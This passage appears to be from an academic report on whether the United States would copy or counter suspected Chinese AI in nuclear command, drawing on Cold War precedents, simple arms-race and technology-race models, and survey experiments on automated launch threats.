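The best-known American proposal came in August 2019, long after Perimeter had become public. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, the nuclear deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) suggested an AI system that would detect an attack, choose a response from those the president had approved in advance, and direct forces to carry it out. They knew that readers would think of *Dr. Strangelove*. They said their system would differ from Perimeter because it would assess the incoming attack itself, and it could respond before anything had exploded. In that respect it would have been more dangerous than the Soviet system, which waited for explosions before responding.

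Their argument rested on shrinking warning time. A RAND engineer they quoted said a hypersonic cruise missile might leave six minutes instead of the usual 15 to 30. They also cited stealthy cruise missiles, which radar might not detect at all. They mentioned Russia's Perimeter as a precedent and listed "weaponized artificial intelligence" among the threats, but they never argued that the United States must have an automated system because Russia or China has one. They offered three alternatives: forces that could better survive a first strike, a policy of striking first on strong intelligence, and American missiles placed close enough to cut rivals' warning time. They wrote that the country's choice among these was "not our primary concern".

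The six-minute figure applies only if the attacker is already close. At five times the speed of sound, a missile covers roughly 550 kilometres in six minutes, so its launcher would have to be off the American coast. O'Brien (2019) pointed out in *Whither Skynet?* that submarines with cruise missiles had posed a similar threat to Washington for decades. Russia's new hypersonic glider, the Avangard, is slower over a long flight than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it would give the president more time. Russia's new nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, could not get near the headquarters of the US nuclear forces in Nebraska.

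O'Brien wanted more AI in intelligence analysis, where people had more data than they could handle, and thought it could help them connect scattered reports in a crisis. But he objected to giving it the decision. A computer playing Go always has the exact position of every piece, whereas in a war an enemy would feed false data to American sensors and then start destroying them. He preferred more ordinary remedies, such as mobile command posts, sealed orders for submarine captains, or restoring in-flight refueling to the president's aircraft.

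Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, told Field that a country whose forces can survive an attack can tolerate some loss of warning time because it can retaliate later. Lowther and McGiffin's answer was that a country that retaliates later has already been hit. A dead hand would not prevent that damage either. A faster launch order might save some American missiles from destruction in their silos, but it would not stop the incoming warheads. Any benefit would have to come from deterring the attack.

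Lowther and McGiffin returned to the subject five years later and put more weight on parity. In *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024), they wrote that the United States had fallen further behind Russia and China, which were expanding their arsenals and strengthening their command systems, and warned of a "widening gap in capabilities". They meant mostly a gap in weapons. An automated system would compensate for it by making an attack harder to plan, so the proposal was closer to countering than to copying. They also still argued from warning time.

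The new version had two modes. In manual mode, the software would process warning data and remind the president which response he had chosen in peacetime for a similar attack. In automatic mode, it would authorise that response itself. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic and tell the adversary that he had done so. This is very close to what Belyakov wanted in 1985, including the notification, so Lowther and McGiffin were in effect proposing to copy a design that the Soviets had probably refused to build. Researchers have since run experiments to test whether such a threat would frighten an adversary into restraint.

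To prevent mistakes, several algorithms of different designs would have to agree before the system passed on an assessment, and a human would step in if they did not. That helps prevent false alarms, provided the algorithms do not make the same errors. But it makes the system less reliable in a real attack. If three algorithms each recognised 95% of real attacks, and their errors were independent, all three would recognise only 86% of them. The system would need a human in about one attack in seven, though it is meant for situations in which there may be no time to consult one.

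Neither article led to an American programme, and the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review later made it official policy to keep a human in the loop. The two articles do show that an American case for launch automation does not depend on a secret Chinese system, since it rests mostly on fast missiles and a growing Chinese arsenal. Evidence of a Chinese dead hand would give supporters of automation publicity and a precedent, but it would not shorten the president's warning time.

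### The Tallinn line and multiple warheads

In the Tallinn case, Americans suspected a system that would have weakened their own deterrent, and they spent heavily in response. By the mid-1960s, satellites had photographed large new launch sites near Tallinn, in Soviet Estonia, and elsewhere in the north-western Soviet Union. The sites lay across the route American bombers would take, but many American missiles would come the same way. The Soviets were already building a missile defence around Moscow. If the Tallinn sites could stop missiles too, much of the Soviet Union might soon have some protection against retaliation.

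CIA analysts thought the Tallinn system was probably meant to shoot down aircraft, partly because the radars at its sites seemed poorly suited to finding and tracking warheads. Military intelligence agencies gave more weight to missile defence. The CIA was right. The system was the S-200, which NATO called the SA-5, a long-range missile for shooting down high-flying aircraft, and most American analysts accepted this by the end of the decade. Those who were still worried then argued that the Soviets might upgrade the sites for missile defence. Analysts could easily make the same kind of argument about a Chinese program that only advises officers.

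The United States countered the suspected missile defense mainly by improving its own offensive missiles with the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV, which allows one missile to send several warheads to different targets. A defender with 100 perfect interceptors could stop 100 missiles carrying one warhead each, but if each missile carried three, 200 warheads would get through. The Minuteman III carried three warheads, and the submarine-launched Poseidon usually carried about ten.

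Tallinn made the MIRV programme easier to justify, and perhaps harder to delay, but did not create it. Ted Greenwood's history of the programme, *Making the MIRV* (1975), finds several motives behind it. Engineers had come up with the idea by the early 1960s from work on satellites and decoys. Targeters liked it because they had more targets than warheads. Robert McNamara, who was trying to hold the Minuteman force at 1,000 missiles, could use it to give the Air Force more warheads without more missiles.

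Later events support the same conclusion. The first Minuteman IIIs with multiple warheads entered service in 1970, when the alarm about Tallinn had mostly subsided. Two years later the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each side to two small missile-defence areas. This removed most of the official reason for MIRVs, but the United States kept deploying them. The Soviet Union began deploying its own in the mid-1970s. Its missiles were larger and could carry more warheads, so American planners began to worry about whether the Minuteman silos would survive an attack.

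The United States also did some copying, in missile defence. The Joint Chiefs and many members of Congress wanted an American system partly because the Soviets were building one, and the Army had been developing the technology since the 1950s. McNamara thought a full system would be a waste, since the Soviets could overwhelm it as cheaply as the Americans could overwhelm theirs. In the September 1967 speech in San Francisco in which he admitted that the United States had overbuilt its missile force, he also announced a thin defence against a future Chinese attack. This met part of the demand to match the Soviets without claiming that the system could stop a Soviet attack. The United States eventually completed one site, in North Dakota, which closed in 1976 after a few months of full operation.

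### The cybernetics scare

The closest Cold War parallel to a fear of Chinese AI is probably the alarm over Soviet cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, living things and societies. The historian Slava Gerovitch describes how Soviet ideologists denounced the subject in the early 1950s and then embraced it. In 1961, as the Communist Party adopted a programme to build communism within twenty years, leading scientists published *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*. They hoped a network of computers could collect economic data across the country and plan production far better than officials with paper forms.

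American readers took this seriously. The CIA set up a group to study the subject, with the analyst John Ford as its leading voice. Declassified papers such as the agency's 1964 memorandum *The Meaning of Cybernetics in the USSR* show how much importance it gave to Soviet writing on cybernetics. In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger Jr., an aide to President Kennedy, warned in a memo that the "all-out Soviet commitment to cybernetics" would give Moscow an enormous advantage. He feared that by 1970 self-teaching computers might be running whole complexes of Soviet industry. He concluded that "we are finished" if the United States went on neglecting cybernetics.

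The commitment was mostly on paper. The mathematician Viktor Glushkov did design a national computer network, but ministries did not want to share their figures with each other or give up control of their factories. According to Gerovitch, they built separate, often incompatible systems, and the national network never appeared. Americans had mistaken a scientific programme for a description of what the state was about to do. They also had the direction of influence partly backwards, since the Soviet military was building its own air-defence computer networks partly in response to SAGE, the American system that linked radars and computers to direct fighter aircraft.

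The White House responded to Schlesinger's warning with a panel of experts. The United States did not start a crash programme in cybernetics or try to run its economy by computer. The Pentagon had begun the research that later produced the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, in 1961 to improve military command and control. The first director of the office responsible started work that same October, about three weeks before Schlesinger wrote his memo. As with MIRVs, a Soviet threat may have made a programme easier to justify, but the Americans had their own reasons to start it.

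### When suspicion led to action

The American response seems to have depended more on what a Soviet system threatened to do than on whether Americans were right about it. They wrongly suspected that Tallinn was a missile defence and deployed MIRVs anyway. Perimeter was real, but they did not copy it even after they knew about it. A missile defence could have made American retaliation fail, so planners had to consider it when they designed their own forces. Perimeter threatened Americans only if they attacked first, so the sensible response was to give up any idea of preventing retaliation by attacking the Soviet leadership. Lowther and McGiffin say that the United States used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not target those leaders directly, although they don't say when. Cybernetics was alarming because it threatened a general loss of economic superiority, but it gave officials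 nothing specific to buy in response.

Existing American programmes mattered at least as much. The United States came closest to copying a rival's system in missile defence, where the Army was already developing one of its own and had supporters in Congress. It countered with multiple warheads, which engineers and targeters already wanted. Launch automation had no comparable support, perhaps because the officers who would have had to ask for it were the people it would replace. These few cases cannot establish a rule, partly because Washington learned about Perimeter too late for its response to be a fair test.

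These precedents suggest different American responses to different kinds of Chinese AI. If American officials suspected a Chinese dead hand, the nearest precedent would be Perimeter, and copying would be surprising. AI that could find American submarines would be more like the Tallinn line. It would threaten America's ability to retaliate, so planners would try to counter it even on doubtful evidence. AI in Chinese warning and decision support is the most likely to lead to an American response that looks like copying. As with MIRVs, American officials who already wanted such tools would probably keep them even if the suspicion turned out to be false.

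## Models of matching under uncertainty

Simple mathematical models can be used to work out which beliefs would make copying a rival worthwhile for a government that weighs costs and risks consistently. They are useful because history doesn't show what American officials would have done if they had been slightly less suspicious of a rival, or if copying had cost slightly more. Real governments are often inconsistent, so the models are better for finding holes in an argument for matching China than for predicting what the United States will do. All the numbers in the worked examples are invented.

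### One government's choice

Let p be the chance, as American officials see it, that a suspected Chinese system exists. If it does and they leave it unanswered, the United States suffers a loss L. Copying costs k, which includes the risk of an accident with the American version, and removes a share r of the loss. On average, doing nothing costs pL and copying costs k + p(1 − r)L, so copying pays only if

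p > k / (rL)

Suppose L is 100 and k is 10. If copying would remove 80% of the loss, the threshold is 10 ÷ 80, or 0.125, so officials should copy a system that they think has a one in seven chance of existing. If copying would remove only 10% of the loss, the threshold is 1, and copying would be no better than doing nothing even if officials were certain that the system existed.

People arguing about whether to match China can therefore go wrong by concentrating on p. Chris McGuire's case against an American dead hand, for example, amounts to a claim that r is small and k is large. A Chinese dead hand would endanger Americans mainly because it might fire by mistake, and building an American one would not make the Chinese one any more reliable.

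For warning and decision support, L may not be a loss at all. Chinese software that screened out false alarms would make Americans safer. If it produced false alarms instead, it would endanger them, but better American software would not correct the Chinese errors. Matching would remove much of the loss only if the danger came from Chinese leaders acting faster than American ones.

Most of the benefit American officials expect from these tools, such as more time for the president to think, does not depend on what China has. In the formula, that benefit reduces k. If it is larger than the cost, k is negative and the tools are worth buying even when p is zero.

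Officials can also counter the suspected system, for example by hardening communications. Suppose this costs 6 and reduces the loss by 60%. The table shows the average total cost of each choice.

| Chance that the system exists | Do nothing | Counter | Copy, if r = 0.8 | Copy, if r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14.5 |
| 15% | 15 | 12 | 13 | 23.5 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 16 | 37 |
| 100% | 100 | 46 | 30 | 100 |

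If r is 0.8, officials should do nothing when p is below 0.1, counter when it is between 0.1 and 0.2, and copy when it is above 0.2. The option to counter raises the threshold for copying from 0.125 to 0.2. If r is 0.1, countering is better than copying, no matter how likely the system is.

A counter may also be useful if the suspicion is false, because communications that can survive a Chinese attack can survive a Russian one too. If that benefit is worth 4, the net cost of hardening falls to 2, and copying is the better choice only when p is above 0.4.

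The same figures give the value of finding out whether the system exists. If the chance is 15%, the best choice without more information is to counter, at an average cost of 12. Officials who could learn for certain would copy the system if it existed, at a cost of 30, and otherwise spend nothing, for an average cost of 4.5. The answer is therefore worth up to 7.5 to them, which is more than the cost of hardening their communications.

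### Assuming the worst

A planner who prepares for the worst case in effect sets p to 1. If r is 0.8, he copies. If the true probability is 5%, copying has an expected loss of 11, compared with 5 for doing nothing. A government might reasonably accept the extra loss of 6 as insurance. McNamara defended the Minuteman programme in roughly these terms.

But to justify copying the Chinese system, a planner who assumes the worst also needs a reason to think that an American copy would help. If r is 0.1, he should counter the system rather than copy it, even if he is certain that it exists.

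Worst-case planners also tend to be cautious about only one danger. Suppose the cost of copying, 10, is made up of 4 for the equipment and a 1% chance of an accident with a loss of 600. A planner who treated the accident as certain, as he treats the Chinese system, would put the cost at 604 and never build anything. More realistically, fear of falling behind might lead to hurried testing and raise the chance of an accident to 3%. The cost would then rise to 22 and the threshold for copying instead of doing nothing would go from 0.125 to 0.275, so the fear would weaken the case for copying.

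### When each side fears the other

So far p has been fixed, but Chinese leaders may decide what to build partly by guessing what the United States will do. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) analyses a game in which two governments decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon, and neither knows how costly the other finds it.

The private cost, c, covers more than money. It is lower for a leader who enjoys the prestige of a new weapon or wants to please the people who would build it, and higher for one who would rather spend the money on reducing poverty. A government that builds alone gains m, and one that is left behind loses d. Its payoffs are:

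| | Rival builds | Rival does not build |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −c | m − c |
| Do not build | −d | 0 |

Let q be the chance that the rival builds. Building is then worth (1 − q)m − c on average, and not building is worth −qd. A government builds if

c < m + q(d − m)

Suppose c is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, and m is 1. The 10% of possible governments with costs below 1 build regardless of what they expect their rival to do. The rest know this, so they put q at 0.1 or more, and those with costs slightly above 1 decide to build as well. That raises q again, and so on.

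| Share of possible governments that build | d = 3 | d = 9 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever the rival does | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| After one round of reasoning | 12% | 18% | 19% |
| After two rounds | 12.4% | 24.4% | 27.1% |
| After three rounds | 12.5% | 29.5% | 34.4% |
| In the end | 12.5% | 50% | 100% |

The reasoning stops when q equals the share of governments that are better off building. If c* is the highest cost at which a government builds, then q = c*/10 and c* = 1 + q(d − 1). Solving these equations gives q = 1/(11 − d) for d up to 10.

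Ten percent of governments would build anyway, and any others that build do so out of fear of the rival. This fear raises the share that builds by 2.5 percentage points when d is 3, 40 points when d is 9, and 90 points when d is 10. The hypothesis about China concerns these additional governments, because they build only out of suspicion.

The share of governments that build is very sensitive to d when d is high. At d = 8, a third build. If both sides overestimated the loss from being left behind by a quarter, raising d from 8 to 10, the share would rise to 100%. The sensitivity is even greater if hardly any governments want the weapon for its own sake. With m at 0.1, only 1% build whatever happens. Fear raises that share to about 9% at d = 9, but still to 100% at d = 10.

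Baliga and Sjöström themselves assume that d is higher than any government's cost. Under that assumption, everyone builds if costs are uniform, as in the example, however small the gain from building alone. More generally, everyone builds if their "multiplier condition" holds. For every cost c, the share of governments with lower costs, multiplied by d, must be at least c. The condition fails if governments with low costs are rare. For example, if d is 12 and only 5% of governments have costs below 2, the product is 0.05 × 12 = 0.6, which is less than 2. The fear can then stop spreading before everyone builds, provided m is small, because a government with high costs will probably not face a low-cost rival and so has little reason to arm.

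They also find that the fear cannot spread if one government's preferences are public knowledge. In the example with d at 10, suppose everyone knows that the American government's cost is above 1.9. If China expects the United States not to build, only the 10% of possible Chinese governments that would build anyway do so. A 10% risk justifies building only if the cost is below 1 + 0.1 × 9, or 1.9, so the United States does decline. American openness about its own reluctance could therefore prevent a race even if China remained secretive. But the United States would have to reveal what it wants, not just publish a list of programmes, and Beijing would have to believe it.

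### How much the United States would lose by abstaining

A government that builds in this game avoids the whole loss d. If building removes only a share r of that loss, rd replaces d in the condition for building. With d at 10 and r at 0.1, rd is 1, and the share that builds drops from 100% to 10%. Fear of the loss then doesn't increase the share that builds, because building barely reduces that loss.

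For support uses, d is low because China would gain little over the United States from software that predicts when a pump will fail. Costs are also low, so both countries will probably buy such software, but their shared interest in working pumps is enough to explain those purchases without matching.

Launch automation also has a low d, in this case because the United States could still retaliate if only China had a dead hand. The danger of an accident makes costs high for most governments, so the multiplier condition probably fails as well. Costs would be lower for a government that doubted its own officers, so China's may not be the same as America's.

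The loss d is hardest to estimate for warning and decision support. It could be high if understanding events a few minutes sooner would decide a crisis. But each side's second-strike capability depends more on whether its submarines and communications survive than on whether its leaders understand the attack first, so the loss looks moderate at most. American officials might still believe it is high, and the example with d between 8 and 10 shows how much that belief can matter.

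For AI that finds submarines, a high d and a low r favour countering. The value of r is low because having the same technology would not hide American submarines.

Countering also reduces the loss from being left behind. Suppose a government that discovered a rival's system could spend 2 on a counter that halved a loss of 10. Its total loss would then be 7 (the 2 it spent plus the remaining 5) instead of 10, and the share of governments that build would fall from 100% to 25%. This works only if the government finds out in time, which is doubtful with software. Otherwise it has to spend the 2 in advance, without knowing whether it needs the counter.

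### Spirals, greed and talk

Long before this game, political scientists had described how fear can produce an arms race. In their spiral model, two sides caught in a security dilemma keep responding to each other until both are worse off. As Baliga and Sjöström recount, Robert Jervis set it out in 1978 as a "stag hunt", in which both sides like mutual restraint best but each would rather arm than be the only one unarmed. If both sides know they share these preferences, they have no good reason to arm. Jervis concluded that spirals happen partly because leaders do not understand them.

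Andrew Kydd's 1997 version adds uncertainty about motives. Some states are greedy and want war, while others want only security. If greedy states are rare enough, the security seekers have no reason to arm. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, equally rare aggressors lead to an arms race because governments vary by degrees in how reluctant they are to arm, and each one alarms another that is only slightly more reluctant. States in Kydd's model can also learn about each other from the arms they build early on. That is harder with software, because a government cannot reassure a rival by forgoing something the rival could not have seen.

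Analysts may also overlook their own country's part in the spiral. According to a chapter in a collection published by the CIA, American analysts almost never recognised in their estimates that Soviet programmes might be partly a reaction to American policy. An analyst with the same habit could report a new Chinese system as evidence of Beijing's ambitions when China had built it in response to an American one.

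A spiral differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by arming whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use a prisoner's dilemma to represent the case for racing to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that equals the best humans at every mental task. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. Each therefore does better by racing, whether its rival races (2 instead of 0) or not (4 instead of 3). They reject this model, partly because one country's racing makes the other more likely to race.

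If AI in nuclear command were a prisoner's dilemma, the United States would adopt it whether or not it suspected China of doing so. The matching hypothesis depends on something more like a stag hunt, in which both sides would prefer mutual restraint but may arm because they mistrust each other. Talks can help in that situation, but not when each side would rather arm regardless. During the Cold War, people who blamed war on mistrust wanted the United States to reassure Moscow, while those who blamed it on weak deterrence wanted toughness. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that they cannot settle that dispute, because they assume mistrust is the problem.

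Given that assumption, they find that talk can help both sides hold back even if no one can enforce a promise. Before deciding whether to build, each government sends a friendly or a hostile message. The messages are informative because some governments send the hostile one, even though all of them want their rival to hold back. Governments that are fairly keen to build care most about doing the same as their rival, and they send the hostile message because it removes doubt about what the rival will do. If both messages are hostile, neither side builds, since each has revealed that it is not one of the most aggressive governments, which pretend to be friendly. If only one is hostile, both sides build. If both are friendly, only the most aggressive governments build.

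In the model, removing governments that are fairly keen to build from the group that sends the friendly message breaks the chain of fear. The chance of an arms race then falls from certainty to almost zero, as long as governments that would build regardless are very rare. Those governments send the friendly message too, but it still reassures because there are so few of them. The Biden–Xi statement on human control was a message of this kind.

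Thomas Schelling had earlier modelled a spiral that starts from a false alarm. Each side knows that the other might attack by mistake, so it becomes readier to attack first, which makes the other side readier too. Baliga and Sjöström point out that talk cannot solve a problem caused by a poor warning system. Better warning software might. In Schelling's model, reliable AI in China's warning centres would therefore benefit Americans if they could tell that it was reliable.

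### Deliberate ambiguity

Beijing may prefer that Americans not know what it has. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, modelled a small power that can try to acquire advanced weapons and can refuse inspections that would show whether it has succeeded. One of their examples of what they call "deterrence by doubt" is Saddam Hussein, who told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction but refused to dispel other countries' doubts because he thought the truth would encourage his enemies to attack.

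Ambiguity can weaken a country's reason to arm. Suppose a large country would have a 70% chance of attacking a small country it knew was unarmed, and a 20% chance of attacking one it knew was armed. If inspections reveal whether the small country is armed, arming cuts the risk of attack by 50 percentage points. If the large country can't tell, the risk is the same either way, say 45%. The small country might still want the weapons to defend itself, but it has less to gain from them. In some versions of the model, both countries are better off as a result.

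The doubt needs some basis, because a big power would not hesitate to attack a rival it was sure never armed. Ambiguity also leads to mistakes, such as attacking a country that turns out to have the weapons. Demanding inspections makes the small power more likely to arm, because it expects the inspectors to expose any weakness.

China is a large nuclear power, so the closest parallel is probably its command system. An American planner who thought that killing China's leaders would prevent retaliation might be tempted to try it during a war. He would be less tempted if he suspected a dead hand, whether or not it existed, so Beijing could get some of the deterrence without building one and risking an automated accident. The Chinese officials who objected that even discussing such systems would undermine deterrence may have had this in mind, though ordinary secrecy would explain the objection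 just as well.

The big power in this model can only attack or hold back. It cannot build a system of its own, the response that matters most to the hypothesis about China. If suspicion led the United States to build new weapons, ambiguity would harm Beijing more than the model allows for. That might help explain why Xi was willing to endorse human control over nuclear use, which reduced doubt about launch automation, while China has kept quiet about AI in warning and decision support.

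### Whether knowing more lowers the risk

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find that two countries racing to develop a technology are both safer when each knows how far the other has got, except when a small lead is nearly enough to decide the race.

In this model, two states race to develop a dangerous technology. Each starts with some research capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety. The state that performs better is more likely to win, and the winner uses the technology. The winner's safety level is the probability that this goes well. If it goes badly, the disaster affects both states.

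In the model, how much a lead matters depends on a parameter called decisiveness. A state that is ahead by 0.2 in performance has a 55% chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, a 77% chance if it is 6, and a 98% chance if it is 20. The more decisive the race, the more a state can gain by cutting corners.

Learning about a rival can make a race safer or more dangerous. If states find they are far apart, they compete less, because the one behind has little hope of winning and the one ahead can be careful and still win. If they find they are close, they cut back on safety to get ahead. In the extreme case where any lead is enough to win, the leader's safety equals its lead in capability divided by "enmity", which measures how bad it would be to lose to that rival. If enmity is 0.9, a lead of 0.9 allows complete safety, a lead of 0.45 brings a 50% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.09 brings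 a 90% chance.

When states know only their own capability, the weaker ones take the most risk because they assume they are behind. For the values Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, secrecy is more dangerous than openness when decisiveness is below about 6, and less dangerous above that.

AI in nuclear command is probably not very decisive. A country with a slightly better program for sorting radar data doesn't win outright, and its rival can still retaliate. The competition may not even be a race. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and found that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI has so many uses besides weapons. On these assumptions, knowing more about China's systems would probably lower the risk, unless the information convinced American officials that China was about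 to gain a decisive advantage.

In one respect, nuclear command is more dangerous than the basic model assumes. In that model only the winner can cause a disaster, but China and the United States would run their systems at the same time, and a false alarm in either could start a war. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which both states contribute to the risk. They find these more dangerous, because each state's caution still reduces its own performance but now provides only part of the overall safety. In the version of the model where states do not know even their own capability, with enmity at 0.9, the formula implies 45% less safety if both states contribute equally than if only the winner does, provided that safety in the winner-only case is below its maximum.

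Making the technology safer would not fully solve the problem either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a rival that is behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or the one behind is not very capable. According to Hatz, they also find that investing in safety can increase the danger by encouraging states to deploy less mature systems sooner. A warning program that made half as many errors as the old one might do more harm if officials trusted it enough to stop having people check it.

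Emery-Xu and colleagues apply their model to the missile gap. The Soviets falsely claimed a large lead without offering proof, and American officials, who believed they were far behind, pursued a risky build-up. On this account, proof of such a lead, had it existed, might have persuaded them to give up the race. The account fits the acceleration after Sputnik but fits the later build-up poorly. The model predicts that a leader will relax, yet the United States ordered most of its Minutemen after learning in 1961 that it was well ahead. Building more missiles is also not the same as cutting corners on safety.

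Their example of the atomic bomb is closer to the fear about AI. American scientists raced against a German bomb that never came near completion, and Albert Einstein later said that he would have "done nothing for the bomb" if he had known. Edward Teller worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and he and his colleagues remained nervous until after the test, even though calculations showed that this was very unlikely. The false suspicion about Germany helped to start the project but was not needed to finish it, since the test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany had surrendered.

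### Wohlstetter's objection

The formula for copying and the 2004 arms-race game both imply that a government has more reason to build the more it expects its rival to build. Albert Wohlstetter thought the American record was more complicated. His *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974) compared 51 forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers, taken from the Secretary of Defense's annual statements from 1962 onwards, with what the Soviets had deployed by 1972. The middle of the forecast range was too high in only two cases, and even the top in only nine. For ICBMs, the middle of the range averaged two-thirds of the true number.

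American spending did not follow the Soviet build-up either. In *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)*, Wohlstetter calculated that the budget for strategic forces, adjusted for inflation, fell from over $19 billion in its peak years, between 1956 and 1961, to $6.77 billion in 1974. Soviet spending rose steadily over the same period. He thought calling this a "race" stretched the word.

Wohlstetter's sample somewhat favors his case. It begins just after the missile gap closed, so it leaves out the two most famous overestimates. The 51 forecasts are also not independent, since an official who underestimated Soviet missiles for 1967 would probably do the same for 1968. An article in The New York Review of Books argued the opposite, that the Soviet threat had rarely turned out worse than the worst case in American estimates. For missile launchers in the 1960s, however, the CIA's own later history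 supports Wohlstetter's finding that the estimates were too low.

Wohlstetter suspected that the embarrassment of the missile gap had pushed forecasters from overestimating Soviet forces to underestimating them. An analyst who has often heard about the bomber and missile gaps may likewise dismiss good evidence of AI in Chinese nuclear command because he doesn't want to be responsible for another false alarm.

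He also argued that a high estimate need not lead to a large response, because "the larger the threat, the more futile response may seem". His main example was McNamara's decision against a full missile defence. In the formula for copying, r can therefore fall as L rises. Suppose a new estimate raises L from 100 to 400, but officials also conclude from it that copying would remove only 2% of the loss instead of 80%. Then rL falls from 80 to 8, and copying at a cost of 10 is no longer worthwhile, even if the system certainly exists.

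Low estimates can also encourage spending. In the early 1950s the United States began an expensive system of air defences, partly because the studies behind it assumed that Soviet ICBMs would not arrive until the late 1960s. Officials might have spent less if they had known how soon missiles would make bombers less important. Underestimating China's AI could similarly lead Washington to invest in a warning system that Chinese technology could soon fool.

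Paul C. Warnke, a former Pentagon official, answered Wohlstetter in 1975 with an essay, "Apes on a Treadmill". According to his grandson's *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (Warnke 2019), he argued that the two sides were pointlessly copying each other's weapons. For example, Moscow had begun to imitate the American response to Soviet missile defences. He proposed that Washington suspend many of its new programmes and keep them suspended only if Moscow held back too. The grandson also says Wohlstetter complained that American spending was too low, but a letter in the Arms Control Association's *Readers Continue the 1974 Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate* (2019) disputes this. The letter seems right, since Wohlstetter thought that American forces had improved on the whole while costing less, and he favoured cutting both sides' forces to equal, lower totals.

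Wohlstetter and Warnke were partly measuring different things. Wohlstetter was right that spending did not spiral, and Warnke was right that the two sides were reacting to each other. A government can respond vigorously to its rival while its budget falls, if its new weapons are cheaper than the ones they replace. By Wohlstetter's own figures, the number of American offensive warheads rose by about half between 1958–60 and 1972, while their average explosive power fell by more than three-quarters.

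Some of the best American reactions countered Soviet weapons instead of matching them. According to Wohlstetter, the United States responded to the danger from Soviet rockets by moving its own missiles into submarines and hardened silos, which made a quick launch less necessary. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) revived his argument in a study of claims that American weapons programmes provoke Soviet or Russian ones. His evidence refutes the idea that they always do, but it doesn't show whether a particular programme did.

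Budgets would be an even worse guide to a race in AI for nuclear command. Software is cheap compared with missiles, and much of it would come from programmes the armed forces were paying for anyway. If the United States installed warning software two years early because of a rumour about China, total spending on nuclear forces might not change.

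## Experiments on reactions to automated nuclear launch

No published experiment seems to have tested whether Americans who suspect China of putting AI into its nuclear command want the United States to do the same. Political scientists have studied related questions, mostly about how people behave once a crisis has begun. Researchers who build formal models have to assume how strongly suspicion would affect a government's choices, and these experimental results offer some check on that assumption.

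### An automated threat over Estonia

Lowther and McGiffin wanted the president to be able to threaten an adversary with automatic launch in a crisis. In *Delegating Destruction*, the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether such a threat works when Russia makes it.

Schwartz and Horowitz argue that most threats to attack another nuclear power are open to doubt, because carrying them out would invite retaliation. They compare the problem to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver must do so to avoid a crash. Handing the launch decision to a computer could make a nuclear threat more believable in a similar way, because the computer would launch when its conditions were met, whatever the consequences.

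Participants read about a crisis in 2030 in which Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version he keeps the final decision, and in the other he announces that Russian AI will launch automatically if early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order.

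Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment three times. In September 2023 they gave each of 800 British citizens one of the two threats. In February 2024 they repeated it with about 1,060 people. This time they removed a sentence that said a computer would make the final decision, since a real system might include an override. In October 2024 they used the revised wording with 117 members of the British Parliament. Because this group was small, each MP read both threats, in random order.

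The table shows how answers differed between the automated threat and the one under Putin's control. "No clear change" means a difference small enough to be due to chance.

| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | higher | no clear change (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Support for using missiles or aircraft anyway | lower | no clear change | about 9 points lower |
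| Perceived chance of an accidental Russian launch | over 13 points higher | higher | no clear change (28.2% against 26.3%) |

In the first study, 20% of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the non-automated one. But more than 40% were still willing to defy Putin when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz later called effects of this size "meaningful but modest" in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026).

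The MPs thought Russia about equally likely to use nuclear weapons in both cases, yet fewer of them wanted to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs felt less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge and preferred not to take the risk. Or the MPs may have thought that such an unusual threat would make a retreat easier to explain to voters. Chance could also explain part of the difference, since 9 points is only about ten MPs. A difference that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time, and with three outcomes the chance that at least one would look this strong is nearer 6%.

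### More defence spending or the same system

Schwartz and Horowitz also asked the public how threatening Russia seemed, whether Britain should spend more on its armed forces and whether it should give up its nuclear weapons. They had predicted that the automated threat would make people more alarmed and more willing to arm, but it made no significant difference to any of these answers. One reason may be that people who had just read about a Russian threat to bomb Britain were already about as alarmed as they could be.

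An earlier version of the paper, *Out of the Loop* (2025), also compares an explicit nuclear threat with a vaguer warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons, which members of the public had read first. The explicit threat made them see Russia as more dangerous, and made them more willing to raise defence spending "significantly" and less willing to disarm. The nuclear threat therefore drove the demand for arms, and putting a computer in charge had no measurable further effect.

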